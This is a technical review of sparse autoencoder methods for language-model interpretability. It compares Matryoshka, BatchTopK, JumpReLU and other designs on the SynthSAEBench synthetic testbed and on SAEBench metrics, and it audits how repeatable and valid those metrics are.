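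*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) reports that Matryoshka designs reduce "hard" absorption, in which the parent latent is inactive, but remain prone to a "soft" form, in which both latents are active and a stronger child activation tends to go with a weaker parent activation. The original synthetic test of the Matryoshka SAE could hardly have revealed soft absorption because its features were either present or absent, with no variation in strength. The 2024 toy model with varying strengths had already produced partial absorption in a standard SAE, so training with the Matryoshka loss on that data would have been an easy check. According to *Tree SAE* (2026), the Matching Pursuit SAE, a rival remedy, recovered a more complicated synthetic hierarchy that the Matryoshka SAE couldn't fully reconstruct.

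### Adoption in Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind used Matryoshka training in Gemma Scope 2, its public collection of SAEs and related tools for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* specifies "a version of Matryoshka loss", combined with JumpReLU, and cites the evidence that this loss reduces absorption. Chanin and colleagues had found a lot of absorption in the original Gemma Scope SAEs. A smaller release, *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, covers every residual-stream layer of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 1B, with narrower inner prefixes than the original Matryoshka design.

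Adoption shows that practitioners found the evidence convincing, but it isn't an independent test. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) evaluates reconstruction, firing frequency and interpretability, but doesn't report absorption rates. It lists as an open problem whether Matryoshka SAEs help resolve feature splitting.

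## Scale: more features than latents, and a larger synthetic testbed

The Matryoshka SAE first did well on a synthetic tree with 20 features in 20 dimensions, where each SAE had 20 latents. Language models probably have far more features than any SAE has latents, most of those features are rare, and their directions overlap. Any of these differences could change which method performs best.

### What changes with size

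Overlap is the easiest of these to measure. It can be defined as each feature's highest absolute cosine similarity with any other feature, averaged over all features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that for random directions this average scales roughly as √(ln *N* / *D*), where *N* is the number of features and *D* the number of dimensions. Increasing the number of features from 16,384 to 1.6 million raises it by only about a fifth, while doubling the number of dimensions cuts it by about 30%. A fairly small testbed can therefore have as much overlap as a large model.

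Rare features are harder to recover. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features when every feature fired equally often. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues also ran a version in which firing rates ranged from about 1 in 16 samples to about 1 in 300,000. TopK's recovery fell to 43%, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent. All four methods still explained about 71% of the variance, because rare features contribute little to it.

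Large dictionaries also tend to have dead latents, which rarely or never fire. Many SAEs add a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones missed. At an L0 of 15, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used this term and still found many dead latents in BatchTopK SAEs, and more in Matryoshka SAEs. Standard L1 and Matching Pursuit SAEs did not have this problem. A design can therefore rank low because its training procedure leaves many latents dead, even if the idea behind it is sound.

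### Hedging and the wrong L0

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE with fewer latents than features mixes correlated features in its latents, because this improves reconstruction. Ideally, each latent would represent a single feature, and the SAE would leave out the rest. Similar mixing happens when the SAE has enough latents but too few of them may fire at once.

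A small example shows both effects. Suppose two perpendicular features, A and B, both have strength 1. A appears alone on 30% of inputs, B alone on 5%, and both together on 10%. B is therefore more common when A is present than when it is absent.

The SAE in this example has one latent, whose activation is the input's projection onto the latent's direction. If the latent points along A, it never reconstructs B, and the average squared error is 0.15. Tilting it 19 degrees towards B makes the reconstruction of A slightly worse but recovers part of B, which lowers the error to 0.115.

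If the SAE has two latents but only one can fire on each input, the correct directions give an error of 0.10, because the SAE loses a feature whenever both are present. Tilting the second latent 38 degrees from B towards A lets it approximate the pair, and the error drops to 0.022.

| | Error with correct directions | Lowest possible error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One latent | 0.15 | 0.115 |
| Two latents, at most one active | 0.10 | 0.022 |
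| Two latents, both may be active | 0 | 0 |

Only in the last row does training have no reason to move away from the correct dictionary.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso saw this tilt when they trained one-latent SAEs on two features. When the second feature fired only with the first (a hierarchy), the latent mixed it in at about a quarter of the first feature's weight. When the two features were negatively correlated, the latent mixed in a negative amount of the second. A strong enough L1 penalty prevented the mixing for weak positive correlations, but not for hierarchies or negative correlations. When the features were correlated but not hierarchical, an SAE with two latents learned both correctly.

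Hedging, unlike absorption, comes from the reconstruction loss, requires only correlated features, and gets worse in narrower SAEs. Narrowing an SAE to reduce absorption therefore increases hedging.

Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging on Gemma 2 2B by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing to train it alongside an unmodified copy. If the old latents had mixed in features that the new ones covered, their directions should shift along the new latents' directions. They shifted this way by more than chance would explain. The effect was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536. In one case they added a single latent, which learned to fire on stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of that direction responded to an HTML attribute used mainly for linking stylesheets.

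A shortage of latents matters for the Matryoshka SAE because its inner prefixes are themselves narrow SAEs. Chanin and colleagues argue that the design reduces absorption but increases hedging. In a four-feature toy model, they made the two distortions nearly cancel by giving the inner reconstruction a quarter of its usual weight. A testbed with one latent per feature would hardly show the hedging, since its full-width SAEs have enough latents.

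Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) report the L0 results in *Sparse but Wrong*. They built a model with five features, of which two fired on average, and started an SAE from the correct dictionary. When they set L0 to 1.8 instead of 2, training moved the SAE away from that dictionary and mixed the correlated features.

The next experiment used 50 features, with an average of 11 active. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary, held to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. A method that always found the correct dictionary would therefore look worse than its rivals at low L0 on a plot of reconstruction against sparsity. Setting L0 too high also mixed features, but many latents stayed correct.

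The right L0 also depends on the SAE's width. With 25 latents for the same 50 features, an SAE should learn the 25 most frequent features, of which 7.6 are active on average. The SAEs whose L0 was closest to 7.6 had the cleanest latents, though some hedging remained.

Nobody knows the right L0 for a language model. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, SAE latents predicted labelled concepts best at an L0 of around 200, whereas many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. On Gemma, BatchTopK and JumpReLU behaved similarly at low L0, but JumpReLU did much better at high L0, possibly because it can set a separate threshold for each latent. A comparison at the wrong L0 may therefore rank methods by how well they perform despite that error.

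### How SynthSAEBench makes an activation

SynthSAEBench combines these difficulties in one testbed. It generates each activation as follows:

1. The benchmark has a fixed set of 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, which an optimiser has pushed slightly apart. The average highest overlap is about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.
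2. Each feature has its own firing rate. The rates follow a Zipf-like curve, in which the rate falls with the feature's rank (here roughly as one over its square root), from 40% for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest.
3. To make firings correlated, the generator draws one normally distributed number per feature, with weak correlations between them. A feature fires if its number exceeds a threshold that matches its rate. For a rate of 5%, the threshold is about 1.64.
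4. A hierarchy then removes some firings. There are 128 trees, in which each feature has four children down to a depth of three, which makes 85 features per tree and 10,880 in total. A child can fire only if its parent does, and at most one child of the same parent can fire. The generator raises the children's initial rates to compensate for the firings they lose.
5. Each firing feature gets a strength. The means run from 5 for common features to 4 for rare ones, with some random variation, and a child is stronger when its parent is.

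The activation is the weighted sum of the directions plus a constant offset:

$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{16384} c_i\, d_i + b, \qquad c_i = z_i \,\text{ReLU}(\mu_i + \sigma_i \varepsilon_i)$$

Here *dᵢ* is a feature's direction, *zᵢ* is 1 if the feature is active and 0 if not, *μᵢ* and *σᵢ* are the mean and spread of its strength, and *εᵢ* is random noise. The formula leaves out how parent features scale their children. On average, 34 features are active.

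The standard SAE has 4,096 latents, too few for every feature to have its own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because they expect any SAE trained on a language model to also have too few. Training uses 200 million samples, enough for even the rarest feature to appear about 100,000 times.

### MCC and the ranking

The benchmark measures how well an SAE recovers the directions with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). It pairs latents with features one to one, choosing the pairs that give the highest total absolute cosine similarity, and averages over the pairs:

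$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} \lvert w_j^{\top} d_i \rvert$$

*L* is the number of latents, *N* the number of features, *wⱼ* a latent's direction scaled to length 1, and *M* the set of pairs.

The MCC matches each latent to at most one feature, so a latent that resembles two features counts for only one. Suppose one latent has cosine similarities of 0.8 with feature 1 and 0.6 with feature 2, while another has 0.6 with feature 1 and 0 with feature 2. Pairing the first latent with feature 1 and the second with feature 2 gives a total of 0.8. Swapping the pairs gives a higher total of 1.2, so the MCC is the average over those two pairs, 0.6.

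With 4,096 latents and 16,384 features, MCC averages over only 4,096 latent-feature pairs, so an SAE could score a perfect 1 while missing three quarters of the features. MCC therefore measures how closely the latents match individual features rather than how many of the features they cover.

The F1 score is computed similarly. It measures how well each latent detects the feature closest to it in direction, averaged over latents.

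Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds at each. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and the best F1 score, which peaked at about 0.88, but they reconstructed poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs explained the most variance but did poorly on F1 and MCC. JumpReLU and BatchTopK were close together on all three measures. The Matryoshka SAEs' scores dropped at low L0, which the researchers attribute to dead latents. They partly fixed this by training the dead latents in each prefix on what that prefix had failed to reconstruct.

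Probes trained on the activations with the correct labels reached an average F1 score of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The activations therefore contain the information, but the SAEs fail to extract it. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, because each probe's threshold was tuned to maximize F1, while a latent counted as "on" whenever its activation was above zero.

Matryoshka's win is less surprising given how the features are arranged. The generator fills the trees with the most frequent features first, and as Chanin describes, the features outside the trees form the rare tail. The 4,096 most frequent features, which an SAE of this size is expected to learn, therefore all belong to trees, and the Matryoshka loss was designed for hierarchies. The Matryoshka SAE's inner prefixes also have 128, 512 and 2,048 latents, which match the numbers of features in the trees' top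 three levels. This may be a coincidence, since the hedging study used the same prefix sizes on Gemma, but the match could still have helped.

### What the ablations change

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also changed one property of the data at a time, mostly training the SAEs at an L0 of 25. With trees that had two children per feature and a depth of six, the order stayed the same, with Matryoshka first on F1 and MCC. This makes it less likely that matching prefix sizes explain its win. Lower firing rates didn't change the overall pattern either. Stronger correlations between features raised the explained variance of most designs and slightly lowered their F1 scores, as expected if SAEs mix correlated features. Changing the number of underlying correlation patterns had almost no effect.

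Chanin and Garriga-Alonso learned more from varying the number of dimensions between 256 and 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more, and most designs explained less of the variance. Matching Pursuit explained more, but its F1 score and MCC fell. They think its flexible, one-at-a-time search exploits accidental overlaps between directions to improve the reconstruction without finding the features.

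The ranking did change when the strength of each feature varied more. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised the standard deviation of the strengths from 0.5 to as much as 10, while keeping the means between 4 and 5. MCC rose and F1 fell for every design, and standard L1 SAEs had the highest MCC at the top of that range. They don't know why these changes happened.

Part of the fall in F1 may come from the scoring. At a standard deviation of 10, about a third of the draws are negative, and the generator sets them to zero. Under the paper's definition the feature still counts as firing, so even a perfect detector would miss about a third of the counted firings and score at most about 0.8. This doesn't affect MCC, and the L1 result on that metric is a real problem for carrying the ranking over to language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they don't know how to set properties such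 as the number of features, the correlations or the overlap to match a language model, and the same seems true of the spread of strengths.

None of these ablations removes the trees or changes the ratio of latents to features, the two settings most likely to affect Matryoshka's lead.

### The same benchmark with a different winner

In an appendix to *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues also ran four designs on SynthSAEBench. Their recovery measure is MMCS, the mean maximum cosine similarity between true and learned features:

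| Design | MMCS, *k* = 20 | MMCS, *k* = 100 | Explained variance, *k* = 20 | Explained variance, *k* = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 | 0.897 | 0.947 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 | 0.844 | 0.889 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 | 0.799 | 0.891 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 | 0.773 | 0.840 |

The two studies disagree about Matryoshka, which beat JumpReLU and BatchTopK in one and lost to both in the other. TopK's first place doesn't contradict the original ranking, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test TopK.

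MMCS is usually the average, over true features, of each feature's similarity to its closest latent, so several features can share one latent and missed features lower the score. By a rough calculation, a dictionary with 4,096 perfect latents would have an MCC of 1 but an MMCS of about 0.35. Matryoshka could plausibly lead on one measure and trail on the other.

The SAEs probably differed in width as well. The appendix doesn't give the number of latents for this run, but it can't have been 4,096 if the average covers all 16,384 features. With that few latents, even an SAE that spread each latent evenly over four features would score only slightly above 0.5, but TopK reached 0.825. A score that high needs very roughly 11,000 latents. SAEs that wide would be much less affected by hedging and would have to learn many more rare features, so the two studies may have tested SAEs on quite different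 tasks, even though they used the same data.

An SAE wide enough for every feature should have an L0 of about 34, so the L0 setting of 20 is too low and 100 is far too high. The results in *Sparse but Wrong* suggest that both settings would produce latents that mix features. TopK still led at both, so the wrong L0 alone can't explain its advantage.

The difference in training is the hardest to assess. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues say they reused the settings from their own synthetic test, but they don't give the training length for this run. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted JumpReLU's settings for their data and used a special treatment for dead latents in Matryoshka. Without that treatment, Matryoshka did worse in their experiments too, especially at low L0.

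The explained variance in the table also suggests a training problem. BatchTopK can distribute its active latents more freely than TopK, so it should reconstruct about as well, yet at *k* = 20 it explains 10 percentage points less of the variance. It may have reached a poor solution that more training or different settings would have avoided. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues similarly suggest that, on their own synthetic data, TopK's stricter rule left training less room to find alternative solutions.

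They don't recommend TopK for language models on this basis. On Gemma 2 2B, TopK SAEs, like the other designs, did little better than versions of themselves with some weights frozen at or near random values. They conclude that TopK's advantage on synthetic data was an artefact of the simplified setup. That goes a little too far, since a small margin over a random baseline doesn't show how TopK compares with BatchTopK or Matryoshka. But the Gemma result doesn't support the synthetic ranking either.

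Rerunning the designs at both widths, with the same training settings and both recovery measures, would show which difference reverses the order. This would take little compute with synthetic data.

### What a lower bound permits

These conflicting results also bear on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's defence of the benchmark as a lower bound. At best, that argument is a reason to reject methods that score badly. A method that scores well could still fail on language models, which may have nonlinear features, other kinds of correlation, or what Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call "unknown unknowns". Matryoshka's first place therefore needs separate support from language models.

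Even rejecting methods that do poorly on the benchmark is safe only if the benchmark is easier than a language model in every way that matters to the method. Overlap between feature directions may be an exception. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that even ten trillion random directions would have an average highest overlap below 0.1 in a model with 6,000 dimensions, compared with 0.15 in the benchmark. Matching Pursuit gets worse as overlap increases, so the benchmark may exaggerate its weakness on large models.

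The benchmark may also lack structure that a method needs. For example, SpaDE would probably do badly on sums of 34 features, but that wouldn't show that it fails on a model whose concepts form separate clusters. The lower-bound argument is much stronger for methods that assume linear features than for methods that don't.

A method can also score low because of the experimental settings. A researcher who saw only the *Sanity Checks* run would have dropped Matryoshka, even though it reduced absorption on Gemma. The standard L1 SAE recovers directions best when strengths vary widely, but it would have been dropped on the default SynthSAEBench data alone. Nobody knows which data are closer to a language model.

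Rejecting a method is reasonable when it fails at several widths and L0 values, after someone has tried to train it properly, and when the cause of the failure also exists in language models. The evidence on absorption in standard SAEs nearly meets these conditions, because researchers isolated the cause in a toy model and found the same failure in every language-model SAE they tested. A single low ranking on SynthSAEBench is not enough to reject a method.

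## Language-model benchmarks: what they rank and how repeatably

Matryoshka SAEs came first in one study on SynthSAEBench and last in another. Researchers would like to settle such disagreements on a language model, but that works only if the benchmark ranks the methods in the same order each time it is run. In 2026, Chanin audited SAEBench, the benchmark they usually use, and found that some of its metrics are repeatable and informative, while two are bad enough to drop.

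### What SAEBench measures

For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a middle layer of each of two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M. They used seven designs: ReLU (the standard L1 SAE), TopK, BatchTopK, Gated, JumpReLU, p-annealing and Matryoshka. For each model and design, they combined three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) with six target values of L0 between 20 and 640, for a total of 252 SAEs. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

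The suite has eight metrics:

- Loss recovered is the same measure of prediction quality that researchers used on the board-game models.
- For automated interpretability, GPT-4o mini describes a latent from passages that activate it. It then uses the description to predict which of 14 other passages activate the latent.
- Sparse probing picks the *k* latents that best separate two groups of labelled texts and trains a classifier on those latents alone. The 35 tasks include recognising a text's language and a person's profession.
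- The absorption metric measures how much of a word's first-letter information sits in latents other than the main ones for that letter.
- Unlearning forces selected latents to negative values and checks whether the model gets worse at questions on dangerous biology while keeping its other knowledge.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) is the profession-and-gender test from the Matryoshka study. It measures how much switching off the latents for the unwanted concept helps a classifier that has confused the two.
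- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the latents for one class, such as dentists, and compares the damage to the dentist classifier with the damage to classifiers for other professions.
- RAVEL copies latent values from one entity to another. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while it still has Parisians speaking French.

The SCR score is the share of the possible improvement that the SAE achieves:

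$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{edited}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

Suppose the biased classifier is right 60% of the time on balanced data, and one trained on the intended concept is right 90% of the time. If switching off 20 gender latents raises the biased classifier's accuracy to 75%, the score is 0.5, because that closes half the gap. TPP is the difference between two drops in accuracy. If the dentist classifier loses 10 percentage points and the others lose 2 on average, the score is 0.08.

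### Which design leads

When L0 is below 100, BatchTopK has the highest loss recovered, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. When L0 is between 100 and 500, most designs are about equal, and only p-annealing and ReLU are still clearly behind.

Matryoshka is fifth in that order, but it leads on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP when L0 is between 40 and 200, and often loses that lead above 200. ReLU performs worst on loss recovered, absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP, but ReLU SAEs with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 perform best on sparse probing with a single latent.

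Because the top-ranked method depends on the metric, it is easy to find agreement after the fact. A testbed that puts Matryoshka first matches five of the eight metrics, and one that puts BatchTopK first matches loss recovered. A researcher who wants to test transfer should therefore choose the metric and the range of L0 before looking at the results. Averaging the metrics wouldn't solve this, because Karvonen and colleagues see no principled way to weight them. Shi and colleagues also advise keeping the scores separate.

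As dictionaries grow from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improve for every design. On absorption and SCR, most designs other than Matryoshka get worse and Matryoshka's lead grows, as in the Matryoshka study. Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of latents that SCR removes and still saw most designs decline, which suggests that the decline is not only due to a fixed number being a smaller share of a larger dictionary.

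The order also depends on the language model, as it does for BatchTopK and JumpReLU. Matryoshka has an advantage on SCR with Gemma but not with Pythia. Karvonen and colleagues think Pythia represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work, and they base their main conclusions on Gemma.

### One SAE, scored five times

Chanin audited the five SAEBench metrics that measure overall quality on ordinary language models (automated interpretability, sparse probing, SCR, TPP and RAVEL). He also included sae-probes, a version of sparse probing added to the suite later. He left out absorption because it measures only one type of failure.

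He first took a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 latents, and ran each metric five times with different random seeds. The SAE never changed, so any change in its score is noise from the metric.

| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
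| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column applies to comparisons of two SAEs scored once each. The difference between two noisy scores has √2 times the standard deviation of one score. Because Chanin estimated that standard deviation from only five runs, he multiplies by 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96, which gives a threshold of about 3.93 times the standard deviation of one score. A gap of 0.005 on sae-probes is therefore no reason to prefer one SAE over the other. Averaging three runs of each SAE lowers the multiplier to about 2.3 by Chanin's formula, although his text gives 1.6.

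On TPP, a single run could distinguish two SAEs only if one scored nearly twice as high as the other. SAEBench's main results are for removing 20 latents instead of 50, and at that setting the required difference (about 0.06) is larger than this SAE's score of 0.045.

SCR is less noisy. With 20 latents removed, the SAE scores 0.26 and the threshold is about 0.03. Karvonen and colleagues report margins of 30–40% for hierarchical designs on SCR and absorption. 30% of 0.26 is about 0.08, which is above the threshold, so noise from re-running the metric can't explain Matryoshka's lead on SCR.

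### Scores that fall during training

A metric can fail for reasons other than noise. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B for 1.5 billion tokens, with L0 set to 50 or 100, and scored them at intervals. SAEs should improve with training, and their scores on reconstruction, sae-probes, sparse probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL's combined measure all rose.

TPP fell as training continued for all four SAEs when the test removed 50 or more latents. SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even when only 10 latents were removed, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Taken at face value, these declines would be a reason to stop training early.

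With longer training, TPP scores rise when the test removes 10 or fewer latents and fall when it removes 50 or more. The fall would reflect a real defect if longer training split concepts over more latents, but splitting should lower scores most when the test removes few latents.

Training length affects how designs compare on SCR. With 20 latents removed and an L0 of 50, SCR fell by 0.065 per billion tokens for BatchTopK and rose by 0.008 for Matryoshka. Matryoshka therefore gains about 0.07 on BatchTopK per billion tokens, almost entirely because BatchTopK's score drops. A longer training run would make Matryoshka compare more favourably with BatchTopK on SCR, even if Matryoshka itself improved little at the task.

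### Large differences and small ones

The metrics ranked these four SAEs in moderately similar orders, with an average Spearman correlation of +0.44 between pairs of metrics. Chanin then tried a harder comparison, training four variants of the Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested prefixes each training step used, with three random seeds per variant. The average correlation fell to +0.08.

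Low agreement could mean that the metrics measure different qualities. That explanation works less well for two settings of the same metric, and sparse probing with one latent had a correlation of −0.4 with sparse probing with ten. (With only four SAEs to rank, these correlations are coarse. Swapping two neighbours lowers a perfect correlation to 0.8.)

Comparing seeds helped Chanin separate the effect of the variant from luck in training. The variant explained more than 20% of the variation in only seven of the 34 scores. Four of these were SAEBench core measures, such as reconstruction error, and the others were RAVEL's combined score and sae-probes with one and five latents. On nine scores, no two seeds had the same best variant, compared with about 13 expected if each seed's best variant were random.

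Small differences matter most in practice, because researchers usually compare a new design with a close relative. A benchmark that can distinguish BatchTopK from Matryoshka may still not show whether a change to the Matryoshka loss helped, even if a testbed clearly detects the improvement.

### Do the metrics track known features?

A repeatable metric can still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin built versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR for SynthSAEBench, where he knew the features. He scored 35 SAEs (five designs at seven L0 values) and compared each metric with MCC, which measures how well the latents' directions match the features' true directions.

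| Metric | Correlation with MCC |
| --- | --- |
| Sparse probing, 16 latents, single features | +0.49 |
| Sparse probing, 16 latents, combinations of features | +0.87 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | −0.03 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | +0.65 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | −0.64 |

Sparse probing did best, but its scores saturate. Almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single features with 16 latents, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP was unrelated to MCC at this setting. It correlated better with MCC (+0.42) when the targets were rare features that the SAEs had too few latents to learn, which suggests that TPP responds to features mixed together in the same latent.

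SCR at 10 latents is unreliable at the top of the scale, though it otherwise looks acceptable. Chanin included a perfect dictionary for the 4,096 most frequent features, with the true directions and activations, and 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher. The correlation also varied with the data, from +0.90 on a version with more variable strengths to −0.10 on a version with more frequent features, though each figure comes from only five SAEs.

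The 35 SAEs behind these correlations differ in L0 as well as in design, and MCC tends to rise with L0 or level off. A metric that also rises with L0 would correlate with MCC even if it couldn't rank designs at a fixed L0. A better test of whether rankings transfer would compute the correlation separately at each L0.

Using this test to choose a benchmark is also somewhat circular. If researchers keep only the language-model metrics that agree with ground truth on SynthSAEBench, and then check whether SynthSAEBench's ranking holds on those metrics, they have selected for agreement. The evidence from repeated runs and from training doesn't have this problem, since it comes from SAEs on language models.

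### Dropping two metrics and keeping sae-probes

Chanin recommends that researchers stop using TPP and SCR. There is strong evidence that TPP scores are noisy, fall during training at larger settings and don't track known features at the usual setting. The case against SCR depends less on noise than on its falling scores and the poor rank it gives the perfect dictionary. Matryoshka still leads on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing if both benchmarks are dropped.

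The most reliable metric in the audit was sae-probes, which Chanin attributes to two design choices. It uses 113 datasets where ordinary sparse probing uses five, so a few odd datasets matter less. It also chooses the strength of each classifier's penalty by cross-validation (testing several values on held-out data), so the result depends less on a setting picked in advance. For sae-probes, the spread between the four very different SAEs was 5.4 to 6.6 times the jitter between checkpoints, compared with 1.8 times for automated interpretability and 14.2 times for reconstruction error.

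However, sae-probes doesn't test an SAE's decoder directions. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a trained SAE, so that every latent fired at the right time but contributed the wrong direction. The SAE's sae-probes score stayed at 0.881, and its scores on sparse probing and automated interpretability hardly changed. Its RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and its SCR and TPP scores fell to about zero. If researchers drop SCR and TPP, RAVEL is the only audited concept metric left that checks the directions. Testbeds that rank dictionaries by cosine similarity do measure the directions, so their rankings can differ from those of sae-probes without either being wrong.

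### How much correlation noise can hide

Even perfect transfer would look imperfect through noisy measurements. The reliability of a set of scores is the share of their variation that comes from real differences between the methods. It is also roughly the correlation one would expect if someone repeated the whole comparison. If the errors on the two sides are random and independent, a standard formula gives

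$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_{\text{testbed}} \times R_{\text{model}}}$$

where the two *R*s are the reliabilities. Suppose the testbed has a reliability of 0.9, the language-model benchmark has 0.5, and the methods' true order is identical on both. The expected correlation is √(0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.67. A researcher who saw 0.67 and concluded that transfer was only partial would be wrong. An observed correlation of 0.4 would correspond to a true one of about 0.6.

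A reliability of 0.5 is plausible. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the single-latent probing score of a BatchTopK SAE had a standard deviation of 0.026 over three seeds. If the true scores of the competing designs also have a standard deviation of 0.026, real differences account for half of the variance in measured scores.

Chanin's four Matryoshka variants give a rough idea of how reliable the benchmarks are when the SAEs are very similar. He ranked the variants separately for each training seed and averaged the correlations between the seeds' rankings. The last column below combines his figures with an assumed testbed reliability of 0.9.

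| Metric | Agreement between seeds | Highest expected correlation with a testbed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reconstruction error | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| sae-probes, 1 or 5 latents | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| RAVEL | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| SCR, 10 latents | −0.20 | No detectable ranking |

These figures are rough, because each comes from four variants and three seeds, and the formula applies only approximately to ranks. Reliability should be higher for designs that differ more. Noise from re-running a metric is only part of the problem. RAVEL had some of the lowest such noise on a fixed SAE, but its ranking of the variants still changed a lot from seed to seed.

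If a benchmark's reliability is 0.5 with one SAE per method, averaging three SAEs per method, each trained independently with a different seed, raises it to 0.75. The expected correlation under perfect transfer then rises from 0.67 to 0.82. Averaging doesn't remove systematic errors, such as comparing every design at the wrong L0 or with too little training.

### Partly random SAEs

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues asked a more basic question in *Sanity Checks*: does a high score show that an SAE has learned anything? They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, along with versions in which they froze part of the network at random values. One version had a frozen decoder and another a frozen encoder. In a third, each decoder direction could move, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. For BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma, at an L0 of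 160, they found:

| | Explained variance | Sparse probing, 1 latent | Sparse probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near its start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The automated interpretability score was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the SAE whose decoder stayed near its initial values. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs and that current metrics can't be used to confirm that an SAE has found meaningful features.

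With three seeds per SAE, the fully trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. The paper's word "match" is therefore too strong for its own results. With so few seeds, the remaining comparisons don't show that the SAEs are equal.

The baselines are also less random than they sound, because an SAE whose decoder is kept near its start can still learn a good deal about the features. The researchers calculate that such a decoder has practically no chance of containing a given feature's exact direction, but it can get much closer than chance. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction starts out almost perpendicular to any given feature, typically with a cosine similarity of about 0.02. Requiring each decoder direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction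 lets it turn about 37 degrees, which can raise its similarity to the feature to 0.6. The researchers also tried a limit of 0.95, which still allows a similarity of about 0.3, and the RAVEL score fell only to 0.681.

The version with a frozen decoder still has a fully trainable encoder. Chanin showed by shuffling the decoder that sparse probing and automated interpretability depend only on the encoder, so it is unsurprising that this version does well on them. It loses 0.17 on RAVEL, which does depend on the decoder. Chanin also tested an SAE with random encoder and decoder weights and an L0 matched to a trained SAE's. It scored far lower than the trained SAE on all six metrics, with 0.745 against 0.881 on sae-probes and about zero on SCR.

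Still, the baselines show how narrow a metric's useful range can be. On automated interpretability, the fully random SAE scored 0.694 and the trained one 0.790. Ten of the 14 passages in SAEBench's version of the test are random, so a judge who always answered "no" would be right about 71% of the time. On single-latent probing, the best frozen version of BatchTopK was only 0.029 behind the trained one, about the size of the variation between seeds. In the same experiment, BatchTopK scored 0.721 and JumpReLU 0.704, a difference too small to rank them.

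### Random language models

A different control randomises the language model and trains the SAE normally. As *Sanity Checks* notes, Thomas Heap and others reported in 2025 that SAEs find features even in transformers with random weights. Karvonen and colleagues responded in SAEBench by training TopK SAEs with about 16,000 latents on Pythia 1B and on an untrained copy of it.

The SAEs on the trained model did much better on sparse probing and SCR, which answers part of the criticism, but only slightly better on automated interpretability. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that Heap's team may have seen a different result because it used another scoring method.

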